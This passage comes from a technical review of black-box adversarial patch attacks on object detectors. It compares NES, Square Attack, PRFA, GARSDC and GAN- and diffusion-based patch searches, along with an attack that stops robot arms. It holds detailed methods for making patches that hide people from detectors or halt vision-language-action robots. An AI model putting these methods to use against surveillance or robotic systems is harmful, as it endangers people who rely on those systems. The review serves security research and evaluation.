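More queries reduce the noise slowly. For the error to shrink to the length of the gradient, the attacker needs about as many pairs of queries as there are pixel values, which is about 9,600 queries for one step on the 40 × 40 patch. With that many queries, the attacker could estimate the gradient for each value separately by raising and lowering that value once. NES saves queries only because a rough estimate is often good enough for a step. Ilyas and colleagues report that NES needed 100 to 1,000 times fewer queries than earlier attacks that estimated gradients value by value.

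A detector's objective also has flat stretches and jumps, which NES handles badly. If the person's row is missing for both variations in a pair, the difference is zero and the two queries add nothing to the estimate. If an objective jumps by 0.18 between the two variations, as PRFA's can when a score crosses 0.90, a σ of 0.001 gives the pair a weight of 90. The weights in the two-pixel example were 0.3 and 0.5 in size, so one such pair would dominate the average. A larger σ reduces this effect but also blurs the detail that the search needs.

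Ilyas and colleagues address the flat stretches, though they tested their method only on classifiers. When the classifier returns only its top labels, they start from a picture of the target class, so that its label is already in the list. They then bring the picture closer to the original image while keeping the label in the list. An attacker who wants a detector to report a false object could similarly start with a patch that shows the object. When the classifier returns no scores, Ilyas and colleagues add random noise to many copies of the image and measure how well the target label withstands the noise. For a hidden person, the equivalent would be the share of noisy copies in which the person's row stays missing. If patch A keeps it missing in 14 of 20 copies and patch B in 18, patch B hides the person more reliably. However, testing many copies for each comparison multiplies the queries.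 In their targeted attacks on a classifier, the median rose from 11,550 queries with all the scores to 2.7 million with only the top label.

### AT-BOD and BB-Patch

Two later papers use a related method, ZO-AdaMM (zeroth-order adaptive momentum method). It also estimates a gradient from random directions, but it compares each variation with the unchanged input instead of with a mirrored variation. It keeps a running average of the estimates, so earlier queries still influence the current step, and it adjusts each pixel's step size according to how large that pixel's past estimates were.

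Elaalami, Olatunji and Zagrouba (2022), in *AT-BOD*, used ZO-AdaMM to make small perturbations that stop detectors from recognising vehicles. On 850 vehicle photographs, the attack caused errors on 89% of samples for YOLOv3 and 61% for Faster R-CNN. On a set of driving scenes, it caused errors on 90% and 42.8%. This shows that gradient estimates can work on detectors, but the search may have needed many queries. The settings allow up to 20,000 iterations, with 10 random directions and batches of 10 images. The paper gives no query count, but if every iteration scores the current perturbation and 10 variations of it on all 10 images, it takes 110 detector calls, and a full run takes 2.2 million.

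AT-BOD also includes a patch, which reached 97.3% on YOLOv3 and 42% on Faster R-CNN with the vehicle photographs. This is weak evidence for query-based patches, because Elaalami and colleagues took the method from Thys and colleagues, who trained with gradients, and optimised the patch with Adam, which also needs gradients. They describe the detectors as black boxes but don't explain where these gradients came from. The abstract mixes results from the two attacks, giving the patch's 97% for YOLOv3 and the perturbation's 61% for Faster R-CNN.

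*BB-Patch* (Kumar, Gupta and Buduru, 2024) uses ZO-AdaMM to train a patch, but only against image classifiers. On ImageNet, a large collection of labelled photographs, the patch cut the accuracy of a ResNet50 classifier from 68.02% to 34.21%. On dashboard-camera pictures of distracted drivers, it beat a patch trained with full access to the model on four of five classifiers. Neither result shows that the same search would work on a detector.

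### Random search with squares

Random search avoids gradients altogether. The attacker proposes a change, makes one query, keeps the change if the objective improves and otherwise discards it. Andriushchenko, Croce and colleagues (2019), in *Square Attack*, developed an efficient version for classifiers. Their main attack may change each pixel value by at most a small limit ε, and it works as follows:

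1. Cover the image with vertical stripes one pixel wide. In each stripe, every colour channel goes up or down by ε at random.
2. Choose a square at a random position. For each colour channel, set the whole square to either +ε or −ε relative to the original image.
3. Query the model. Keep the square only if the objective has improved.
4. Repeat steps 2 and 3 with smaller and smaller squares until the attack succeeds or the budget runs out.

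The first squares cover 5% of the image. In a run of 10,000 queries, their area halves after 10, 50, 200 and 1,000 queries, then four more times. On a 640 × 480 image, the side of the square would shrink from 124 pixels to 8. The large squares quickly produce a rough pattern, which the small ones then refine.

The shape of the block matters because the first layer of a convolutional network applies small filters, for example 3 × 3 pixels, at every position in the image. A filter responds most strongly when all the pixels under it change together. A block of 10 × 10 pixels covers 64 complete 3 × 3 filter positions, a 5 × 20 block covers 54, and 100 scattered pixels usually cover none. Andriushchenko and colleagues compared these shapes on a ResNet-50 classifier with 1,000 images. Attacks with squares needed 73 queries on average, those with rectangles 93, and those with the same number of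 scattered pixels 339. Giving every pixel in a square its own random sign raised the average from 73 to 153, and starting from random noise instead of stripes raised it from 73 to 91.

The method is easy to adapt to a visible patch. The squares stay inside the patch, and they can take any colour because the limit ε no longer applies. In a 40 × 40 patch, 5% of the area is a block of about 9 × 9 pixels. The attacker repaints one such block, submits the image and compares, for instance, the highest remaining person score with the score before the change.

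Random search makes better use of a small query budget than NES because every query can improve the patch. With 4,000 queries and 100 per gradient estimate, NES takes 40 steps, while random search tests 4,000 changes. If the attacker wants a universal patch and scores each candidate on 50 photographs, 4,000 detector calls are enough for 80 proposals but not for one NES step, which takes 5,000 calls with 50 pairs. Random search also handles jumps in the objective better, since it only checks whether the new value is lower. But where the objective is flat, no proposal counts as an improvement and the search stays where it is. It also rejects any change that would help only in combination with a later one.

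### Several rectangles per query

PRFA adapts Square Attack to detectors. It changes each pixel value by at most 0.05 on a scale from 0 to 1, or about 13 of the 255 brightness levels in an ordinary image. It spreads these changes over the objects in the image, so the result isn't a printable patch. PRFA is still relevant to patch attacks because it tests pixel searches on a detector's boxes and scores under the same conditions.

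Liang and colleagues make three changes to Square Attack.

**Object regions.** PRFA places its blocks only where an object is likely to be. The idea comes from two attacks with full access to the target model, in which the strongest changes were concentrated around the outlines and key points of objects. The regions can come from another model's segmentation or key points, but Liang and colleagues used only the attacked detector's output in the reported experiments.

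**Parallel blocks.** PRFA starts by changing four blocks per query and reduces the number to one as the search goes on. This covers the image faster, but the attacker gets only one result for all four blocks. If one block lowers the objective by 0.04 and the other three together raise it by 0.05, PRFA discards all four changes, including the useful one. Liang and colleagues prove that parallel blocks speed up convergence, but the proof assumes that the detector responds smoothly to small changes, which is doubtful for an objective that jumps.

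**Sign flips.** PRFA reverses the sign of the change in one half of each square, so one half gets brighter while the other gets darker. Liang and colleagues had noticed that a detector is more likely to split a region into several boxes if its parts carry different noise. Uniform squares worked best in the classifier experiment, but the best block for a detector may well be different, because splitting an object into wrong boxes has no equivalent in classification.

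For the test, Liang and colleagues took the first 100 images of the COCO validation set and allowed each search about 4,000 queries per image. Two of the detectors, ATSS and FCOS, are one-stage designs, and SignHunter is a search that estimates only the sign of each gradient entry. The table gives the mAP after each attack, averaged over IoU thresholds from 0.5 to 0.95:

| Detector | No attack | NES | SignHunter | Square Attack | PRFA |
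|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Faster R-CNN | 0.51 | 0.49 | 0.39 | 0.28 | 0.21 |
| YOLOv3 | 0.45 | 0.41 | 0.39 | 0.25 | 0.24 |
| ATSS | 0.54 | 0.52 | 0.40 | 0.23 | 0.20 |
| FCOS | 0.54 | 0.53 | 0.27 | 0.21 | 0.23 |

NES barely reduced any detector's performance. That fits the arithmetic above, since it had only a few thousand queries to estimate gradients for a whole image. NES might still work on a patch, where the attack has far fewer values to set and can change each one much more.

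Most of the improvement over NES came from block-based random search, which Square Attack already used. PRFA's additions clearly helped on Faster R-CNN, where it lowered mAP to 0.21, compared with 0.28 for Square Attack, and averaged 3,331 queries instead of 3,786. On YOLOv3 the two reached almost the same mAP, with PRFA averaging 2,949 queries and Square Attack 3,192. On FCOS, Square Attack did slightly better. With only 100 images, mAP differences of 0.01 or 0.02 mean little. Most of the query averages are also close to the cap, which limits how well they measure speed.

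Liang and colleagues also added the three changes one at a time on Faster R-CNN:

| Search | mAP | Average queries |
|---|---|---|
| Squares anywhere in the image | 0.28 | 3,787 |
| Squares in object regions | 0.26 | 3,667 |
| Object regions and sign flips | 0.24 | 3,342 |
| Object regions and parallel blocks | 0.22 | 3,513 |
| All three | 0.21 | 3,331 |

Parallel blocks lowered mAP the most, and sign flips saved the most queries. The paper credits flipping with 29% of the fall in mAP, measured from a baseline of squares anywhere in the image, and 97% of the saving in queries, measured from squares in object regions. If the first baseline is used for both, flipping accounts for about 71% of the saved queries. Flipping saves 325 queries if it comes before parallel blocks, but only 182 if it comes after them.

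Restricting the search to object regions is of little use to a patch attacker, because the patch already confines the search to a small area. Parallel blocks and two-tone blocks could both be used inside a patch, but these experiments don't show whether they would help there.

Perturbations made by querying one detector also worked on others. Those made on Faster R-CNN cut YOLOv3's mAP to 0.22. Three gradient-based attacks trained on Faster R-CNN cut that detector's own mAP to 0.05 or less, far lower than the query-based attack did, but left YOLOv3's at 0.40 or above. Perturbations made on FCOS cut YOLOv3's mAP to 0.16, lower than the 0.24 reached by querying YOLOv3 itself. Evidently 4,000 queries were not enough to find the most damaging perturbation for YOLOv3, and starting from a good perturbation made on another detector might have saved many queries.

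### A genetic algorithm with a borrowed start

GARSDC, the attack by Liang, Li and colleagues, uses such a starting point. A genetic algorithm keeps a population of candidates, copies features from the better ones into the worse ones (crossover) and adds random changes (mutation). GARSDC's population is only two perturbations, with the same limit of 0.05 as in PRFA. Before the first query, the attacker makes one with gradients on a local copy of Faster R-CNN and the other with gradients on a local copy of SSD, an older one-stage detector. The two detectors use different kinds of network, so the perturbations have different features for crossover to combine.

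The search then picks a random block that covers 5% of the image at first and less later. It divides the block into four parts and runs the genetic algorithm in each. The algorithm compares the objective values of two perturbations for that part, passes features from the better one to the worse one, and also mutates the worse one. The search then merges the results and continues with the best. The parts must be small because a genetic algorithm makes slow progress on two million values at once.

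The abstract says that GARSDC reduces queries "by about 1000 times" compared with PRFA. This can't mean a thousandfold reduction:

| Detector | mAP without attack | PRFA: mAP (queries) | GARSDC: mAP (queries) |
|---|---|---|---|
| ATSS | 0.54 | 0.20 (3,500) | 0.04 (1,837) |
| FCOS | 0.54 | 0.23 (3,395) | 0.15 (3,106) |
| GFL | 0.59 | 0.31 (3,570) | 0.16 (1,838) |
| CenterNet | 0.44 | 0.25 (3,697) | 0.12 (2,817) |
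| YOLOX | 0.52 | 0.31 (3,220) | 0.23 (2,691) |
| DetectoRS | 0.61 | 0.41 (3,925) | 0.28 (2,938) |

The phrase means about a thousand fewer queries, a reduction of roughly 29%. Liang, Li and colleagues later give the average reduction as 980 queries, and the figures in the table give 1,013. A thousandfold reduction would leave three or four queries per image. Even on GFL, where the reduction is largest, PRFA needs less than twice as many queries as GARSDC. The fall in mAP is more impressive, since GARSDC leaves it about 12 percentage points lower than PRFA does on average.

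The paper's ablation shows how much of this comes from the borrowed start:

| Search | Starting point | GFL: mAP (queries) | YOLOX: mAP (queries) |
|---|---|---|---|
| PRFA | its own | 0.31 (3,571) | 0.31 (3,220) |
| PRFA | one borrowed perturbation | 0.21 (3,359) | 0.31 (3,175) |
| Genetic algorithm on the whole image | one borrowed perturbation | 0.25 (3,401) | 0.42 (3,600) |
| GARSDC | one borrowed perturbation | 0.18 (3,037) | 0.31 (3,170) |
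| GARSDC | two borrowed perturbations | 0.16 (1,838) | 0.23 (2,691) |

On GFL, starting PRFA from a borrowed perturbation produces two thirds of the total fall in mAP, without any genetic algorithm. With the same single start, GARSDC is only slightly better than PRFA on GFL and no better on YOLOX. A genetic algorithm on the whole image is worse than PRFA on both detectors. The second borrowed perturbation reduces the number of queries the most, saving about 1,200 of the 1,733 queries on GFL and 479 of the 529 on YOLOX.

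The comparison between GARSDC and PRFA is therefore uneven, because GARSDC needs gradients from local detectors and its query count excludes the work done on them. This may hardly matter to a real attacker, since anyone can download Faster R-CNN and SSD, but it could matter more if the target differs greatly from the local models. GARSDC had its best result on ATSS, and Liang, Li and colleagues suggest that the perturbation from Faster R-CNN transfers especially well to it. Both detectors use a ResNet to extract features. YOLOX has its own type of network, and the attack left it with an mAP of 0.23.

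A patch attacker could similarly train an initial patch with gradients on a local detector, then refine it with queries to the target. The initial patch would help even if it didn't fool the target, as long as it lowered the target's scores enough for the search to start closer to success than it would from random colours.

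## Searching the latent space of an image generator

An attacker can also shorten the search by making the patch with an image generator. The generator turns a latent vector, a short list of numbers, into a picture, and the attacker searches for a better vector instead of better pixels. Lapid and colleagues built the main query-based attack of this kind on detectors, Black-Box Naturalistic Patch (BBNP), which hides people from the detector with pictures that look more like photographs than noise.

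### About 120 numbers instead of 196,608

BBNP takes its generator from a generative adversarial network (GAN), a pair of networks trained against each other. The generator makes images from random vectors, and the other network tries to tell those images from real photographs. By the end of training, the generator's images resemble the photographs. The attacker uses a GAN that someone else has already trained, keeps the generator's weights fixed, and changes only the vector during the attack.

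A colour patch of 256 × 256 pixels has 196,608 values, while BBNP's latent vector has about 120 (the paper gives both 120 and 128). A gradient estimated from scores gets noisier as the number of values grows. If the attacker tests 70 candidates, in 35 mirrored pairs, the typical error with 196,608 pixel values is about 75 times as long as the gradient itself, and 50.5% of the estimated signs are right if all the values matter equally. With 120 latent values, the same 70 tests give an error about 1.9 times as long as the gradient, and about 70% of the signs are right.

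The comparison overstates the disadvantage of pixel searches a little, because a patch often takes up far less than 256 × 256 pixels in the photograph. An attacker could search a 40 × 40 grid of 4,800 values and enlarge the result. The error would then be about 12 times as long as the gradient, which is still much worse than in the latent space.

Each latent value also affects the whole picture, so changing one might alter the colour of a large area or the outline of an animal. Random pixel noise changes neighbouring pixels in different directions, so much of its effect cancels out. Square Attack also reduces this cancellation by repainting whole blocks.

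Searching the latent space may miss the most damaging patch, because a generator trained on photographs can produce only a tiny share of all possible patterns. Hu, Kung and colleagues (2021) had already accepted this limit in *Naturalistic Physical Adversarial Patch for Object Detectors* to get less conspicuous patches. They also searched a GAN's latent space, but used the detector's gradients.

### One round of BBNP

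Let z be the current latent vector. In each round, the attacker

1. adds random noise to z to make n variations, z + σδᵢ
2. runs the generator on each variation, which gives n candidate patches
3. pastes each candidate onto the people in the training photographs, at a fixed proportion of each person's box
4. submits the images and computes each candidate's loss from the returned scores
5. estimates the gradient by weighting every noise vector with its candidate's loss, as NES does for pixels
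6. moves z against the gradient and clips the result to an allowed range.

With g as the estimated gradient and α as the step size, the last step is

new z = clip(z − αg)

The paper's pseudocode leaves z out of the update. As written, it would replace z with the latest step and lose the progress of all earlier rounds. The equation in the paper's text includes z, so the omission is probably a misprint.

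Clipping keeps the vector in the region where the generator makes believable pictures. If the limit were 2 and a step took one value from 1.9 to 2.3, clipping would set it to 2. Without a limit, the search could push the input so far that even a fixed generator might not make a natural picture. Pavlitskaya, Codău and Zöllner (2022) ran into a related problem in a gradient-based attack, described in *Feasibility of Inconspicuous GAN-generated Adversarial Patches against Object Detection*. When they optimised the input of a generator they had trained on pictures of flowers, the patch got darker with every round.

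Besides the person scores, the loss includes the total variation and class terms. The total variation term removes speckle that a printer or a distant camera would lose anyway. The class term keeps the patch recognisable as, for example, a dog. Without it, the search could drift towards smooth images that resemble nothing in particular. The attacker has both the generator and the classifier, and so can compute exact gradients for these two terms.

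Lapid and colleagues calculate that a good gradient estimate takes two evaluations per latent value, or 240 per round. They used populations of only 50, 70, 90 and 110 candidates, and the middle sizes gave the lowest loss. They suggest that a noisier estimate makes the search explore more. But they also call the effect of population size marginal, so the differences may be due to chance.

An evolution strategy like this one is centred on a single vector. *Adversarial attacks to image classification systems using evolutionary algorithms* (2025) instead describes evolving a population of latent vectors with simple variation operators. Its targets are image classifiers, which return a score for every class, so it doesn't show how well this method would work with a detector's shorter output.

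### The person test

Lapid and colleagues tested BBNP on INRIA Person, a collection of pedestrian photographs, against five detectors. Three are small YOLO models: Tiny-YOLOv3, Tiny-YOLOv4 and YOLOv5s. The others are SSD-L, a light version of SSD, and L-DETR, a light transformer detector. On Tiny-YOLOv3, four of the searches separate the effect of the generator from the effect of the search method. The table gives the AP for people after each attack:

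| | Random search | Evolution strategy |
|---|---|---|
| Pixels | 79.6 | 77.7 (NES) |
| Latent vector | 68.2 | 23.2 (BBNP) |

Replacing random search with an evolution strategy lowers AP by 1.9 points in pixel space and by 45.0 points in the latent space. The generator alone accounts for 11.4 points. Most of the effect therefore comes from combining the two, as expected from the noise calculation, because an evolution strategy needs an estimate of the gradient that is at least roughly correct, which is possible with 120 values.

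Random search may be a weak baseline here. Lapid and colleagues cite a hyperparameter-tuning method that draws every trial independently. If they used it in this form, the search never builds on its best vector so far. A random search that made small changes to that vector and kept the improvements might come closer to 23.2.

BBNP was less effective against the transformer, L-DETR, than against the other four detectors, leaving it with an AP of 57.3. Lapid and colleagues rank Tiny-YOLOv4 as the easiest target. On YOLOv5s, BBNP left a lower AP than the other black-box attacks, which left between 53.5 and 73.6.

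### Did the other searches learn anything?

Lapid and colleagues also tested every patch on detectors that the search had not queried. These transfer results allow a simple check on the baselines. If querying SSD-L helped a search adapt its patch to that detector, the patch should work better on SSD-L than one the same search made by querying L-DETR.

| Search | SSD-L: patch made on SSD-L | SSD-L: patch made on L-DETR | L-DETR: patch made on L-DETR | L-DETR: patch made on SSD-L |
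|---|---|---|---|---|
| Random search, pixels | 67.4 | 67.8 | 88.7 | 88.3 |
| NES, pixels | 67.2 | 67.5 | 87.7 | 88.5 |
| Square Attack | 62.8 | 62.4 | 86.3 | 87.8 |
| Sparse-RS | 64.0 | 61.8 | 82.2 | 82.5 |
| Random search, latent vector | 61.9 | 66.8 | 87.0 | 81.8 |
| BBNP | 37.2 | 56.0 | 57.3 | 76.7 |

Sparse-RS is a random search designed for attacks that change only a few pixels. Like the other three pixel searches, it gained almost nothing from querying its target. For example, the patch that NES made on SSD-L lowered SSD-L's AP by only 0.3 points more than the patch it made on L-DETR. The pixel searches' patches probably affect these two detectors little more than a coloured square covering part of a person would. Random search in the latent space gained 4.9 points on SSD-L but lost 5.2 on L-DETR. Only BBNP clearly gained on both detectors, by 18.8 and 19.4 points.

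This is good evidence that BBNP's queries guide its search, but weaker evidence that BBNP beats pixel searches in general, because the pixel searches in this test hardly worked. They did better on YOLOv5s, whose AP fell to 61.7 with a Square Attack patch made on YOLOv5s itself, compared with 83.5 with one made on SSD-L.

Square Attack's patch from YOLOv5s also left Tiny-YOLOv3 with an AP of 32.5, even though the search never queried Tiny-YOLOv3. BBNP's AP of 23.2 on that detector looks less remarkable compared with 32.5 than with the 77.7 from NES. Tiny-YOLOv3 is evidently easy to fool with a pixel patch, as long as the search finds a suitable one.

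### Best of eight, and other reservations

The published comparison uses BBNP's best result from eight settings, while some of the baselines had only one. Trying more settings tends to lower the best AP even if all the settings are equally good. If the results of eight equally good settings vary by chance with a standard deviation of 3 points, the lowest will on average be about 4 points below their mean. That is too small to explain the 45-point gap on Tiny-YOLOv3, but it could change the result of a close comparison. Tuning might also have helped the pixel searches more than it helped BBNP.

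Lapid and colleagues also compare BBNP with two gradient-based attacks, including Hu and colleagues'. On each of YOLOv5s and SSD-L, BBNP beat only one of the two. It is still notable for a black-box attack to beat even one attack with full access to the detector, though an attack that keeps its patch natural loses some strength, which makes it easier to beat.

The paper's claims about its settings are inconsistent in places. It concludes that a higher weight on the class term strengthens the attack, but doubling that weight weakened the attack in most of the matched runs. It also states that larger patches lower the loss, as expected, but later that smaller patches are more effective, "likely due to their compactness". Researchers who want to use BBNP would need to test patch size again.

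It is also unclear how well the patches work once printed. An earlier version of the paper called the attacks "physical" in its title and showed photographs of printed patches hiding a person from Tiny-YOLOv3 and Tiny-YOLOv4 in low and bright light. It concluded that the real-world tests had demonstrated the patches' efficacy, but example photographs show only that a printed patch can work, not how often it does. The current version drops "physical" from the title, leaves real-world settings to future work, and lists patch size, material, movement and changes of light as possible obstacles.

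### Transfer between detectors

The patch BBNP made by querying L-DETR left Tiny-YOLOv3 with an AP of 45.6, Tiny-YOLOv4 with 44.1 and YOLOv5s with 45.8, all lower than the 57.3 on L-DETR itself. The patch it made by querying SSD-L left L-DETR with an AP of 76.7. An attacker who has queried a robust detector may therefore get good results on weaker ones without further queries, but a patch made on a weaker detector may not work as well on a robust one.

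Lapid and colleagues claim "superior transferability" for BBNP. With patches made on L-DETR or SSD-L, the claim doesn't hold on Tiny-YOLOv4:

| Patch made on | BBNP: AP on Tiny-YOLOv4 | Sparse-RS: AP on Tiny-YOLOv4 |
|---|---|---|
| SSD-L | 50.1 | 43.6 |
| L-DETR | 44.1 | 39.3 |

Here the pixel patches from Sparse-RS were stronger, although Sparse-RS had gained almost no information about the detectors it queried. On Tiny-YOLOv3 and YOLOv5s, BBNP's patches from the same two detectors were the strongest by a wide margin. Lapid and colleagues found that a patch made on Tiny-YOLOv4 transferred best to the other two YOLO models, which they attribute to weaknesses the YOLO designs share.

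### The naturalness survey

The search is also meant to produce patches that people don't notice. Lapid and colleagues asked 40 people to rate nine patches from 1 (least natural) to 7 (most natural), then converted the mean ratings to a scale from 0 to 100:

| Patches | First | Second | Third | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| BBNP | 58 | 74 | 85 | 72.3 |
| Hu and colleagues | 54 | 100 | 25 | 59.6 |
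| Conventional patches | 30 | 12 | 0 | 14.6 |

Both sets of generated pictures look far more natural than the conventional patches. (The average of 30, 12 and 0 is 14.0, not 14.6.) BBNP's lead over Hu and colleagues is much less certain. Hu and colleagues produced the most natural patch of the nine, and their average is lower because one patch scored 25. With three patches per method, choosing different patches could reverse the order.

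The scale is also hard to interpret. If it runs from the lowest possible rating to the highest, all 40 people gave the patch that scored 100 a 7 and the patch that scored 0 a 1. More likely, the conversion set the lowest-rated patch to 0 and the highest-rated to 100. In that case the scores only compare the nine patches with each other, and 72.3 doesn't mean that a patch is 72% as natural as a real photograph, for which the results give no score.

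The survey participants also judged whether the patches seemed authentic, which differs from what an attacker needs. A large picture of a dog on someone's chest may attract a passer-by's attention however realistic the dog is, although a realistic picture would be less likely to look like an attack.

### How much strength a natural picture costs

Attacks that use gradients show how much the restriction to natural pictures weakens a patch, because a weak result is less likely to come from a poor search. Pavlitskaya and colleagues report only a small loss. Their patches from pretrained generators affected YOLOv3 about as much as conventional patches did. When they instead trained the generator and the patch together, the patches looked realistic but were weaker. Another version removed more boxes around the patch, but its generator no longer learned to make flowers. Their single-image experiments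 all used the same COCO photograph, so the similarity to conventional patches may not hold more widely.

Miao, Li and colleagues (2024), in *AdvLogo*, found a much larger cost. They made patches on seven detectors in turn and tested each patch on all seven, using INRIA Person. The ground truth was the detector's own output on clean images, so the mAP without a patch was 100. Averaged over the seven detectors, the results were:

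| Patch | mAP on the detector it was made on | mAP on the other six |
|---|---|---|
| Trained directly on pixels | 13.0 | 46.8 |
| From a GAN (Hu and colleagues) | 57.4 | 59.9 |
| From a diffusion model (AdvLogo) | 34.5 | 47.9 |

With full access to the detector, the pixel patch is far stronger than either natural patch. The GAN patches are almost as weak on the detector they were made on as on the others, which suggests that this generator can produce few images that disrupt detection. An attacker with only queries can still do better with a generator, because a search over pixels with noisy gradient estimates may never find the stronger patches that pixel space contains.

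A natural-looking patch can also get past a defence that looks for patches. Miao and colleagues applied Segment and Complete, which finds patches in an image and removes them. It raised the average mAP on the other detectors from 46.8 to 55.3 for the pixel patches, but only from 47.9 to 48.3 for AdvLogo's natural-looking patches, which made AdvLogo's the stronger attack after the defence.

### What changes with a diffusion model

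A diffusion model makes an image by starting from random noise and removing a little of it in each of many steps. Models such as Stable Diffusion do this in a compressed latent space, guided by a text prompt, and then use a decoder to turn the finished latent into pixels. In *Diffusion to Confusion*, Lin, Chu and colleagues (2023) presented what they believed to be the first natural-looking patches made with a diffusion model to attack detectors. They wanted to avoid the careful tuning that earlier methods needed, as well as mode collapse, in which a GAN produces only a few kinds of image. They claim that their patches look better and have "acceptable" attack performance. *Natural Adversarial Patch Generation Method Based on Latent Diffusion Model* (2023) also emphasizes the more natural look of its patches.

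In AdvLogo, Miao and colleagues gave Stable Diffusion 2.1 the prompt "a dog, 8k" and searched for starting noise from which the model would generate a dog that disrupts the detector. After each test on the detector, they used its gradients to adjust the noise and generated the picture again in 20 steps. The starting noise should follow a normal distribution, and changing it directly spoiled the picture. They therefore applied a Fourier transform, which rewrites the noise as a sum of waves, and changed the waves. This spreads every change over the whole latent and disturbs the distribution less.

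They also adjusted the model's representation of an empty prompt, which the model compares with the real prompt at each step. With YOLOv2 as the training detector, the four versions left the other six detectors with these average mAPs:

| What the search changed | Average mAP on the other six |
|---|---|
| Nothing | 73.9 |
| Empty prompt only | 71.7 |
| Starting noise only | 55.4 |
| Both | 44.1 |

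The first row is a control, in which an ordinary generated picture of a dog, with no attack, lowers mAP from 100 to 73.9. About half of the finished patch's effect would therefore have come from covering people with any such picture. The subject of the picture also matters. The finished patch left an average mAP of 54.0 with the prompt "a tree, 8k", compared with 44.1 for the dog. An attacker with only query access could try a few prompts first and start the search from the best one.

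For a query-based attacker, a diffusion model has a serious disadvantage compared with a GAN. The latent of a 512 × 512 image in Stable Diffusion has 64 × 64 × 4 = 16,384 values, more than 100 times as many as BBNP's vector and more than three times as many as a 40 × 40 colour patch, so the search would lose much of the advantage that made BBNP work. Generating each candidate also takes many passes through a large network instead of one, which adds no queries but makes a search with tens of thousands of candidates slow.

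AdvLogo avoids both problems by using gradients. Miao and colleagues found that calculating the full gradient through all the steps took too much computation, so they used an approximation that treats the model's later noise predictions as constant. They use "black-box" to describe transfer to detectors that were not used in the search.

The survey *Adversarial Diffusion Across Modalities* (2026) lists four diffusion-based attacks on detectors, including AdvLogo. Three make patches and one alters the whole image. The survey doesn't describe any of them as working from queries alone. As of October 2026, no one appears to have published a query-only diffusion patch tested on an object detector.

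### A query-based diffusion search against robots

The closest existing attack is DURA, which Han, Yao and colleagues (2026) present in *Hidden in Plain Sight*. It makes patches against vision-language-action models, which control robots. Such a model receives a camera image and an instruction such as "pick up the cup" and returns the movements the robot should make. In DURA's black-box version, the attacker sees only those movements and tries to bring them close to a chosen target, such as standing still.

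DURA starts from an ordinary picture. It adds noise to the picture's latent, about halfway to pure noise, and then uses the diffusion model to remove the noise step by step. After each step, DURA estimates which change to the latent would bring the robot closer to the target and makes that change. To keep the picture natural, it blends in 20% of the latent that the model would have had at that step without an attack.

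The estimate uses the same principle as NES. DURA makes K noisy variations of the latent, decodes each into a patch, pastes the patches into a batch of camera images and measures the loss, which is the squared distance between the robot's movements and the target. The direction is

g = (1/K) × Σ (lossₖ − b) × √αₜ/√(1 − αₜ) × noiseₖ

Here b is a baseline, such as the average loss. Subtracting it removes the large common term that mirrored pairs remove in NES. The number αₜ comes from the diffusion model's noise schedule and approaches 1 as the picture becomes clean. The variations therefore start large and shrink, so the search determines the broad content of the picture before its details.

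Han and colleagues compared DURA with NES on pixels in simulated tasks. An attack counted as successful whenever the robot failed its task, and robots also fail without being attacked:

| Patch | OpenVLA: failed tasks | π₀-FAST: failed tasks |
|---|---|---|
| None | 23.5% | 14.5% |
| Ordinary picture | 39.5% | 20.8% |
| NES on pixels | 42.3% | 31.3% |
| DURA, queries only | 86.0% | 100.0% |

On OpenVLA, the NES patch caused hardly more failures than an ordinary picture. When Han and colleagues made the patches on a version of OpenVLA trained on real-world data and tested them on the simulated tasks, NES caused failures in 39.3% of the tasks, slightly fewer than the ordinary picture, while DURA still caused failures in 79.3%. NES's poor performance in pixel space matches BBNP's results on SSD-L and L-DETR. The results also show that a latent space much larger than a GAN's can still be searched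 with enough queries.

Han and colleagues used 204,800 queries per patch (100 updates of 2,048 queries each), nearly twice the roughly 110,000 that MohajerAnsari and colleagues give for BBNP. The true count may be higher, because DURA tests each variation on a batch of images. If 2,048 is the number of variations and a batch holds 16 images, as in the paper's timing tests, the robot's model processes about 3.3 million images per patch. In a separate test with smaller budgets, the failure rate was 49% with 128 queries per update and 100% with 2,048.

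They also printed a patch and put it in front of a real robot arm that was placing a slice of bread in a basket. The arm stopped when the patch came into view, continued when they took it away and stopped again when they put it back.

An attacker could use the same search against a detector by replacing the distance to the target movement with the sum of the person scores, but the search would have less information to use. A robot's model returns numbers for every image, so almost any change to the patch changes the loss a little, but a detector's final list stops changing once the person's score falls below the reporting threshold. With large variations at the start, many candidates might hide the person in some photographs and not in others, and the estimate would depend mostly on the resulting jumps in the loss.

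## Choosing the patch's place and size under a query limit

BBNP always covers the same share of each person's box and changes only the picture on the patch. An attacker targeting a single photograph can also look for the best place and the smallest size that works. PatchBandit, the image-specific attack by MohajerAnsari and colleagues, searches for place, size and texture together, but each query used to test a new place leaves one fewer for improving the texture.

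### How much the place matters

In an early experiment, Liu and colleagues found that DPatches of 20 × 20 pixels lowered the mAP of Faster R-CNN to a similar value whether they were placed randomly or at a fixed position. This may not hold for attackers limited to queries, because Liu and colleagues trained the patches with gradients, and that access may have let them make up for a poor position.

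In *Breaking the Illusion*, Schack, Petrovic and Saukh (2024) moved a finished patch around an image of an indoor scene. It stopped hiding a tennis racket from YOLOv3 once the patch's edge was about 400 pixels from the racket's bounding box. Larger patches hid more objects. For image classifiers, *Benchmarking Adversarial Patch Selection and Location* (2025) reports that guided placement raised attack success by 8 to 13 percentage points over random or fixed placement.

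Earlier black-box attacks searched for a position with reinforcement learning, in which a program called an agent learns from rewards which choices work. *PatchAttack* (2020), which targets classifiers, uses textured patches in its main attack. In its monochrome version, the agent picks only the corners of plain grey rectangles, so it searches just four numbers per rectangle. *Simultaneously Optimizing Perturbations and Positions for Black-box Adversarial Patch Attacks* (2022) uses an agent to choose both the position and the pattern, mainly against face recognition. PatchBandit replaces the agent with a simpler statistical method, Thompson sampling.

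### Thompson sampling with three positions

Russo, Van Roy and colleagues (2017), in *A Tutorial on Thompson Sampling*, explain the method with three options, which can stand for three places to put a patch. Suppose the attacker has counted how often a patch at each place lowered the person's score:

| Position | Tries | Successes | Chance of being chosen next |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chest | 1,000 | 600 | 82% |
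| Pavement | 1,000 | 400 | about 0% |
| Legs | 5 | 2 | 18% |

A greedy attacker always picks the chest and never finds out whether the legs are better. An ε-greedy attacker usually picks the chest and otherwise picks at random, so it wastes as many tries on the pavement as it uses on the legs. With Thompson sampling, the attacker draws a plausible success rate for each position, based on the results so far, and picks the position with the highest draw. The draws for the chest are all close to 0.6, and those for the pavement are close to 0.4. After only five tries, the rate for the legs could plausibly be anywhere from about 0.1 to 0.8, and the draw for the legs is higher than the draw for the chest 18% of the time.

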